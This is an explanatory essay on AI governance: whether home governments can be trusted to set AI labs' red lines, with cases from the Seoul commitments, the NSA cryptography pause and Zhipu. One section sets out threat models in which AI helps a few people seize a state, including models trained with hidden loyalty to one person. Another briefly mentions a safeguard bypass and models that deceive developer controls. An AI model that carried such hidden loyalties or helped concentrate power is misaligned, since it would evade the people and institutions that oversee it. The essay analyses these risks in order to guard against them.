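# Whose government sets an AI lab's red lines when the home state is itself a source of risk

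## What are AI red lines, and what part do home governments play in them?

An AI red line is a limit on building or using AI that a company or government says nobody may cross. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often called labs, began publishing such limits in 2023. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen of them promised to define the levels of risk they would not exceed, with input from the government of the country where each has its head office. The promise relies on that government being a sound adviser. This assumption is harder to defend where the government is authoritarian, owns the lab, or buys the lab's models for its armed forces. Each of these situations applies to at least one of the companies that signed.

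### Capability thresholds and use limits

An AI "red line" can mean either a capability threshold or a use limit. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, whoever holds the model. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, sets one such threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. A use limit restricts what a customer may do with a model, regardless of the model's ability. For example, a developer might ban customers from using a chatbot to compile files on political dissidents, which even a fairly weak model could do.

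Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing nonprofit METR, meant capability thresholds when she welcomed the Seoul promises as "red lines" for AI development in the British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant use limits when reporters asked him in 2026 about his company's possible role in a US military strike. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine AI companies, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate "our red lines" because a human had kept the final decision. A lab can test its own model against a capability threshold, but to check whether a customer has kept to a use limit, it needs information from the customer, which a defence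 ministry may not share.

A safety framework is the published document in which a developer sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model in the lowest tier adds little to what a search engine offers. A model in the middle tier gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model in the top tier lets an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without human involvement. OpenAI does not release a model until safeguards reduce the remaining risk to a level it accepts. A developer may set out its use limits in a different document, as Anthropic does in its Usage Policy.

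### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The commitments are voluntary promises by companies, and the ministers who met in Seoul the next day issued a separate statement. The text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. Three mention home governments explicitly, and a fourth refers to governments in general.

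Under Paragraph I, which deals with risk assessment, companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The possible evaluators include independent third parties, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The last phrase lets a government nominate a tester, though the company only has to consider what the tester finds.

Under Paragraph II, the core of the promise, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitors how close its models have come to them. It should define these thresholds with input from "trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. The text names no agreement, though the Biological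 Weapons Convention would be an obvious one. The two requirements can conflict. If officials privately prefer a looser line than their country's treaties allow, the second requirement gives the company a reason to hold to the treaty. But it covers only agreements the home state has chosen to join.

Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they carry all this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, again including the home government or a body it appoints, "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, each company should explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public help assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework, so a company that involves no government can comply by saying so.

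A footnote defines the home government as "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". For most companies this gives a quick and clear answer, but the answer does not depend on who owns the company, where its data centres are, who its customers are, or which countries would suffer if somebody misused the model.

Under this text, governments can give input, but companies make the decisions. Companies set the thresholds, weigh the test results and choose what to do next without needing anyone's permission, and the commitments contain no procedure for handling disagreements. If a lab does defer to its government, it does so because of its own practice or national law. The phrase "as appropriate" is undefined, so a lab that distrusts its government could judge consultation inappropriate, though it might not dare to. The commitments list home governments among the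 "trusted actors" and make no provision for one that is untrustworthy.

### Setting, checking and enforcing

An AI red line requires three jobs: setting a threshold, checking whether a model has crossed it, and enforcing the consequence. A government may do any one of these without the others, and arguments about "government oversight" of AI often go wrong by treating them as one.

Larkfield is a lab with its head office in California. A model crosses the bioweapon threshold in its framework if it can guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through making and releasing a known pathogen. Larkfield's staff wrote that threshold and showed a draft to federal officials, who asked for a stricter one. Larkfield kept its own, which the Seoul commitments did not prohibit.

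A year later, a new model comes close to the red line. In trials, novices using the model plan far more of the steps correctly than novices using a search engine, and Larkfield's scientists cannot rule out that the model has crossed the line. OpenAI writes that it has treated a model as having crossed in such doubtful cases, but Larkfield does not have this practice. Larkfield also gives the model to CAISI, the AI testing centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, including biological ones. CAISI's testers conclude that Larkfield's model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive reads both sets of results, decides that new filters on biology questions deal with the danger, and approves the release.

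So the company's management decides, which is close to real practice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can demand an outside review. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with competitors' models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove that power.

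CAISI knows about the crossing because Larkfield invited it in. Two state laws do oblige developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. As the Future of Life Institute sets out, the term covers four kinds of event:

- a breach of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
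- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A threshold crossed in Larkfield's own trials is none of these, so neither deadline starts to run.

The Seoul commitments give nobody outside the company the power to overrule the chief executive. US federal policy in June 2026 did not create a routine way to do so either. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). National security agencies are to build a framework for evaluating the risks. The order expressly rules out interpreting that framework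 as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos model. The government used export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

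Anthropic and the US government gave different accounts of why the directive was issued. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, but it considered the technique narrow and the same results available from rival models. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) said the company's "recklessness" over the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

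Whether or not it was right about the danger, the government in this case enforced a consequence without having published a threshold. Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this process did not meet that standard. This case shows that Larkfield's government can also overrule a release, using a law that has nothing to do with the promises made in Seoul.

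Suppose instead that CAISI had found the model safe and officials wanted it released quickly, but Larkfield's own scientists said no. The Seoul text would leave that decision with the lab too. In paragraph IV, companies commit, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below their thresholds. The company must enforce this line against itself, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable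 model of its own. The argument is a serious one in a race, but paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do.

If Larkfield moved its head office to Beijing or Abu Dhabi, the wording of the commitments would stay the same, but the consequences for a company that refuses its government might be very different.

### Who signed and who published

The original sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had six home governments. Going by the headquarters listed in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea had Naver and Samsung Electronics, the United Arab Emirates had G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Canada had Cohere, France had Mistral AI, and China had Zhipu. Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA joined later. The British government last added names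 to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

All sixteen had promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) listed published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list includes G42 but not TII, the other signatory from Abu Dhabi. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six companies that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

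Twelve still appears to be the latest full count as of December 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, confirmed that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published. Its reviewers attributed Zhipu's grade largely to Chinese regulation and gave little credit to the company's own safety work. The Institute did not grade the other six, so one of them could have published since METR's count.

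A published framework also may not contain a usable red line. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, though the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other terms, such as estimates of risk or the setting in which a model is deployed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) separately scored the twelve developers' documents against a common standard and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. A company that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. If a lab's red line is that vague, even a well-intentioned home government has little to check the lab against.

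### What four US companies have written about governments

Outsiders noticed early on that the frameworks contained little about governments. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that Anthropic's policy at the time mentioned communication with governments in only one narrow case. IAPS asked companies to specify when they would alert the authorities, and wanted a government or industry body to standardise the thresholds.

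Under the current documents, governments still have little say in setting thresholds. When OpenAI identifies the risks it will track, it draws on feedback, where appropriate, from academics, industry bodies, "the U.S. government, the European Commission and other government agencies". The home government is therefore one adviser among several, including a foreign regulator. Anthropic gives no government a part in setting its thresholds. In the long run it would like "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would judge whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. If that governance takes the form of national regulation, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules.

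The table compares what four companies have written about notifying governments and the kinds of people their bioweapon thresholds describe. The Future of Life Institute reports Google DeepMind's and Meta's notification promises, and METR quotes the two companies' thresholds as of December 2025.

| Company | Telling a government | Misusers in the bioweapon thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No duty to report a crossed threshold; will share policy recommendations on new weapon threats with policymakers | People with basic technical training; a well-resourced team |
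| OpenAI | Reports incidents where the law requires it, and considers other outreach where "advisable" | Novices; experts |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims to share" relevant information if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Meta | Gives authorities a summary of its risk assessments for internal use, "as appropriate" | From small, low-skilled cells to a group with extensive resources |

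Google DeepMind comes closest to promising to report a crossed threshold, but it states this only as a conditional aim. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body. The firm deadlines come from outside the labs. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and Anthropic has a separate compliance document for incident reports under California and EU law. Neither California nor the EU is a home government in the sense of the Seoul commitments, so these American labs owe their most definite reporting duties to authorities other than the one the commitments single out.

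None of the thresholds in the table mentions the developer's own government as a possible misuser. They classify misusers by skill and money, and Google DeepMind's covers only those with up to medium resources, which excludes a major state. From March 2025, Anthropic's policy came closer, with a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons work of "moderately resourced state programs", but the current version of that threshold refers to a well-funded team and doesn't mention states. OpenAI tracks election interference and the undermining of democratic processes, which a government could commit against its own citizens, but it doesn't specify who might commit them and calls its approach to that category exploratory.

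Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, have the broadest wording. Anthropic says that once AI can automate most AI research, a developer should be able to argue that its models do not significantly raise the odds of anyone causing a catastrophe, including users "backed by top-tier states". Read literally, that covers the United States, though Anthropic does not say so. In the same passage, it does name a company's own chief executive as someone whose access to the models may need restricting.

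Anthropic has confronted its own government's conduct through limits on how its model can be used. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. Anthropic's capability thresholds played no part in the refusal, and nothing the Pentagon asked for would have crossed them.

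## When is a home government a sound judge of the line, and when is it not?

A home government is a sound judge of an AI red line when it would suffer from the danger and would have to obey the limit itself. Most governments meet both conditions for bioweapons in the hands of terrorists, but few meet them for surveillance of their own citizens, because they are the most likely users of it. The Seoul commitments treat these cases alike, whatever stake the government has in the lab.

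### Four reasons to defer

The case for deferring to a home government has four premises: the government answers to the public, has secret information about threats, can enforce a limit, and bears the harm if the limit is wrong.

Accountability matters because a threshold is partly a value judgement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its 2025 report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, separates the question of whether a model has a dangerous ability from the question of whether safeguards make it safe enough to release. Testing can do much to show whether the ability exists. How much danger people should accept in return for the benefits is a political question, and the Forum writes that answering it "requires inclusive public discourse". Voters can dismiss a government that answers it badly, but they can't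 dismiss a lab's chief executive.

Secret information gives governments an advantage over labs. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to obtain pathogens, or which foreign services are trying to break into a lab. Weapons scientists with security clearances can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is right, but a lab's staff often cannot.

A government can make up for the weakness of voluntary pledges to pause because it can enforce a pause on all the developers in its territory at once. Those developers then have much less excuse to continue on the grounds that their competitors would, though the government cannot bind developers abroad.

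Finally, a government bears more of the harm than a company does. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the state must treat the sick and keep order, and its leaders may lose office, while the lab's shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

### Which premise fails in which role

An authoritarian ruler is not accountable for a bad threshold, because citizens cannot vote the ruler out and courts and newspapers cannot safely challenge the decision. The state can still enforce the threshold, which makes matters worse for a lab that disagrees. The state may also be less well informed than it looks, since officials who fear punishment have reason to hide bad news. The ruler does have reason to prevent an epidemic or an AI system that nobody controls, because either would threaten the regime as well as its subjects, and Chinese official statements treat some AI risks as serious. But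 a ruler has no similar reason to prevent harm to dissidents.

A government that owns an AI lab can't be relied on to enforce the lab's red lines. Suspending the lab's best model would reduce the value of the state's own asset, and the regulator and the lab's chairman may report to the same person. The state also collects the model's profits, while the people the model harms may live abroad, so the state bears less of the net harm. Ownership does give the state better information, because a government board member may see test results that an outside regulator would have to request. A democracy can reduce the conflict of interest by giving the shares to one ministry and the regulatory powers to an independent agency. A state with a minority stake still has a financial motive to loosen a limit, but it may not have the power to do so.

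Most of the harm from a military customer's use of a model falls on the people its weapons or surveillance systems target, not on the military. Classification also weakens accountability by hiding the use from voters and most legislators. The state's secret information is an advantage when it advises a lab on terrorists, but when the state is the customer, secrecy keeps the lab from seeing how it uses the model. The state can also turn its enforcement power against the lab's limits, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two use limits.

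One government can play all three roles, and its departments may disagree. A health ministry may want a strict limit on biological research tools while the army wants an exception. "Input from the home government" could mean either department's view, and the Seoul text does not specify which department a lab should ask.

### How the conflict changes with the hazard

The table shows whether a state in each role gains or loses from a strict limit, meaning one that binds the state as well as everyone else. The entries are judgements about incentives, and a particular government may act against its incentives.

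| Hazard | Authoritarian ruler | Owner or investor | Military customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons | Gains: an epidemic would threaten the regime too | Gains safety; loses some income if releases slip | Gains, unless it has a secret weapons programme |
| Offensive hacking | Mixed: safer networks, but fewer tools against rivals and dissidents | Mixed: safer networks, but a less valuable product | Mostly loses: gives up a weapon, though its own systems become safer |
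| Loss of control | Mostly gains: an uncontrolled system would obey no ruler; loses if rivals race ahead | Gains safety; loses income and market position through delay | Gains reliability; loses speed against rivals |
| Domestic surveillance | Loses a main tool of rule | Loses sales to police and security agencies | Loses if it also watches people at home |
| Autonomous weapons | Loses forces that would never refuse an order | Loses arms sales | Loses a military advantage, unless rivals accept the same limit |
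| Seizure of power | Loses: the limit would bind the ruler | Officials who control the lab lose; the public gains | Leaders who plan a coup lose; the institutions they serve gain |

States' interests are closest to the public's on bioweapons and loss of control, but even there they don't fully match. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret bioweapons programme. A government may fear loss of control and still set a loose threshold because it fears a rival's progress more, as labs did when they weakened their pledges.

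Company thresholds mostly cover the hazards in the top half of the table. The Frontier Model Forum says all its members' frameworks cover at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI. It adds that governments in different jurisdictions generally acknowledge these risks, while culture may shape how people see other risks.

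A lab and its government may also agree about bioweapons because the lab's limits barely restrict the government. Developers' thresholds for weapons of mass destruction mainly concern poorly resourced groups, such as terrorists, rather than major powers. This agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two would agree about surveillance, where the government would have to give something up.

### What government testers have found

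The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, also tests models by agreement with the developers. OpenAI described some of the two institutes' results in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with another method of hijacking the agent could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

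These results support the premise that governments have useful expertise. They are weaker evidence that a government can maintain a red line against a lab's wishes, since OpenAI had invited the testers and a quick repair was a small burden. Both tests also concerned outsiders who misuse a model. Either institute would find it much harder to report that its own government was misusing one.

In 2026 the US government began to set a threshold of its own. The executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create classified tests of a model's hacking ability. As McDermott explains, the agencies were also to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Crossing this threshold triggers a request for the voluntary early access that the order set up, not a ban.

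The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no expert outside the government can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would have no financial stake in a developer's success. The proposal would deal well with technical errors and pressure from companies, but it would do less about the government's own conflict of interest, because the Department of Defense would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them.

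The public cannot judge the new threshold. The White House announced that the framework had met its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. Large companies had seen a preview, but open-source developers mostly had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

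Some secrecy makes sense here, because published test questions could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. But an agency can keep its questions secret while publishing who decides, what follows from a decision and how a developer can appeal. OpenAI was more open about its own line in the same period. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first.

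The government may already do more than the order describes. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but does not name the models or the legal power involved. If he is right, the US government is willing to restrain its leading labs even at some commercial cost, which counts in favour of deference. But no voter or outside scientist can check whether it restrained the right models for good reasons.

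### The NSA and the pause in cryptography research

The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and it also protects the US government's most sensitive systems. A newly discovered weakness in widely used encryption therefore helps with the first job and threatens the second. In 2026 the agency had to deal with several such discoveries at once, all made by AI labs.

VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

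All three companies did pause, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters article, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's came almost to a standstill in November. News of the NSA's request became public only in December. The agency was by then considering further rules:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
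- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking discovery

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them promptly to the government and restricted access to the findings. They described no immediate threat to the public. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Because the companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, the statement is not independent evidence about the government's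 conduct.

The NSA may have made its request to protect the public, by keeping dangerous methods away from thieves until everyone could change their encryption, or to keep the methods for its own use. Its behaviour fits both explanations. On 2 December it publicly urged the operators of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. The warning came sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, and the NSA followed it with specific guidance. An agency that cared only about exploiting weaknesses would have had little reason to do this. But the NSA did not say which algorithms were weak, and a right to a first look would give its code-breakers a head start on everybody else.

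Cryptographers have reason to distrust the NSA. In 2014 NIST withdrew its recommendation of a random number generator after leaked documents raised fears that the NSA had put a backdoor in it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the NSA gave out the most useful technical information about the new weaknesses, even though much of the field regards it as a malicious actor. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, said very little. Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

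Only some of the reasons for deferring to a home government hold in this case. The NSA had the expertise, and it obtained a pause without any legal order that Reuters could identify. The United States would also suffer badly if criminals or foreign spies broke its encryption. But the public could not hold the agency to account for a request it did not know about, and the agency's work gives it a use for the weaknesses it asked the labs to stop looking for.

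Even those affected by the request disagree about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". He called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. That interest is a reason to listen to the NSA, but it also creates the conflict. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the sources in the Geo News article said Anthropic lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind.

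A short pause to let people replace weak encryption is easy to defend, but an indefinite one is less so, particularly if the NSA continues the same research itself. The agency would be a more credible judge if it had a fixed deadline for telling an affected algorithm's maintainers about the weakness, and if a reviewer with access to the secrets and no role in code-breaking checked its decisions.

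### Could AI help a few people take over a state?

A state that sets limits on AI might itself fall into the hands of a few people who use AI to take it over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to carry out orders and civil servants have to run the government. Any of them can refuse, and a plot fails if enough of them do. An AI system that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could make many of these people unnecessary. The report describes three ways in which this could lead to a coup:

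- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at a developer trains a model to serve one person, and hides this from the army or ministry that later relies on it.
- **Exclusive access.** A handful of people control AI that is far more capable than anything their opponents can use.

*AI-enabled coups*, the report's online summary, says that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to plot a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

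So far, nobody has carried out such a coup. The argument depends on a government giving AI systems real control over force or administration before anyone can reliably check whom they obey. A cautious army might never do this. It might also insist on several suppliers, so that one developer's hidden loyalty could not spread through the whole force. The argument is strongest in an arms race, because an army that fears falling behind a rival would have less patience for such precautions.

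If the argument is even partly right, a head of state should not have the final word on a threshold for helping somebody seize power. The leader might set it too loosely. A strict threshold with an exemption for the government could be just as dangerous, because it would take the most capable AI away from courts, legislators, journalists and rival agencies while the leader kept access. Davidson and colleagues warn about this kind of exclusive access. A rule that allows any lawful use does not solve the problem either if the leader can change the law or choose the officials who interpret it.

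However, companies are less accountable than elected governments, so distrusting a president's judgement about AI is not enough reason to trust a founder's instead. Nobody votes for a lab's chief executive, courts rarely review a decision to release a model, and a company under commercial pressure has the same financial motive that makes a state owner a poor judge. The people who train a model can also plant secret loyalties in it more easily than anyone else. And if a lab could overrule an elected government on defence, a private company would be making a public decision.

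This reply refutes the proposal that labs should decide alone, but it is weaker against the proposal that neither side should be able to loosen a limit alone. When a company refuses to supply a tool, the government can still buy or build another and defend that choice in public, whereas forcing the company to supply it removes a check and puts nothing in its place. The reply also depends on voters knowing what their government has decided. Elections give the public little control over a classified threshold or a private request to a lab, so an elected government that acts in secret loses much of its advantage over a company.

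### Why security against theft does not stop a home state

Labs protect model weights because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove its refusals. Securing weights against a capable foreign intelligence service is difficult and requires encryption, isolated computers, close monitoring of staff and rules that stop any one employee from copying the files. RAND, a US research organisation, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the highest intended to resist the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

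All these measures separate authorised people from unauthorised ones, and a home state can change who is authorised. Officials can send an order to the company's lawyers. The employees who hold the keys then open the system as usual, and the monitoring software records a legitimate transfer. A rule that two employees must approve the transfer does not help if the law requires both to agree.

The laws a government can use to compel a lab differ by country. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents make companies prioritise national defence contracts. Lawyers can dispute whether this covers a model's weights or how a company trains it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers issue a notice requiring a company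 to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied, and generally forbids the company to reveal the notice.

In 2025, after press reports that British ministers had demanded access to encrypted data, Apple withdrew its strongest form of cloud encryption from British customers. A foreign company can respond to such an order by giving up a feature or leaving the market, but a lab can't easily leave the country that holds its head office, its senior staff and perhaps its main data centres. It could divide the keys among employees in several countries, so that no single government could compel all of them. But the home state could still prosecute the managers within its reach, and the arrangement would give other governments leverage over the lab.

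Better security can strengthen the home state's position. If it keeps out foreign spies and criminals, the developer and its government may be the only ones with access to the most capable models. That is still better than leaving the weights open to theft, particularly when the main danger is a bioweapon. But protection against the home state has to come from law, through courts that can reject a government order and legislators who can find out about it, and an authoritarian ruler controls both the courts and the legislature.

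## What happens when the home state is authoritarian, as with Zhipu in China?

Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, has not published a red line. The Chinese government has not published a binding one for severe risks either. Its binding AI rules mainly govern what chatbots may tell the public, while its warnings about weapons and loss of control appear in documents that carry no penalties. Outsiders therefore have no public threshold to examine if they want to know whether an authoritarian state has set a bad one for its lab.

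### Who owns Zhipu

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. The company, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM family of language models and has released the weights of its main models for anyone to download. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). By November, subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use GLM-5.4 (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). Lü (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Zhipu's managers expected to launch GLM-5.5, about four times the size of the existing base model, in December.

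Zhipu has state investors, but its founders appear to control it. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) names the founder Tang Jie and the chairman Liu Debing as the key controlling shareholders. A December 2025 stock exchange filing under the company's legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, lists Li Juanzi, a co-founder and Tsinghua professor, as a director. Funds owned by Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and Chengdu, invested in 2025. Zhipu raised about $558 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before the public can, included "Beijing's core state-owned capital", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

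The state's power over Zhipu therefore comes less from the shares it holds than from the permissions the company needs. Zhipu must register its public chatbots. In June 2026 the company, listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, also proposed a second listing in Shanghai, which requires the consent of Chinese regulators. But officials also have reasons to be lenient. In *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), the Beijing government celebrated the Hong Kong listing as proof of the city's place at the front of the global race, so it will not be keen to suspend the company's best product.

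Most of Zhipu's revenue in 2024 came from models installed on customers' own computers, according to its prospectus. It would be hard for Zhipu to check whether those customers kept to limits on use. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that Zhipu was offering AI infrastructure to foreign governments and state-owned firms, and that Zhipu's leaders often met Communist Party officials. OpenAI competes with Zhipu for this business, so its account needs independent confirmation. The US government put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, but Zhipu denies military ties.

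### What Zhipu has published about severe risks

Lack of interest may not be why other Chinese companies stayed away from Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached several before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by METR's last count.

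Zhipu has given different reasons for not publishing a safety framework. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said it had an internal plan for controlling artificial general intelligence but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. By December 2025 it had told the institute that it was developing a plan for existential risks. In the 2026 survey it again said it had an internal plan, and explained that the field was moving fast and the solutions were still uncertain. Neither explanation fits the commitments Zhipu made in Seoul, which apply to the frontier models that companies build now. Other signatories published frameworks despite the same uncertainty.

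Zhipu does describe some internal safeguards. It told the Future of Life Institute that at least ten technical staff work on product safety, that it logs and analyses all internal use of its models, and that it has emergency contacts at government agencies. It also said it could return users worldwide to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours. Such a rollback can only apply to models that Zhipu hosts itself, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

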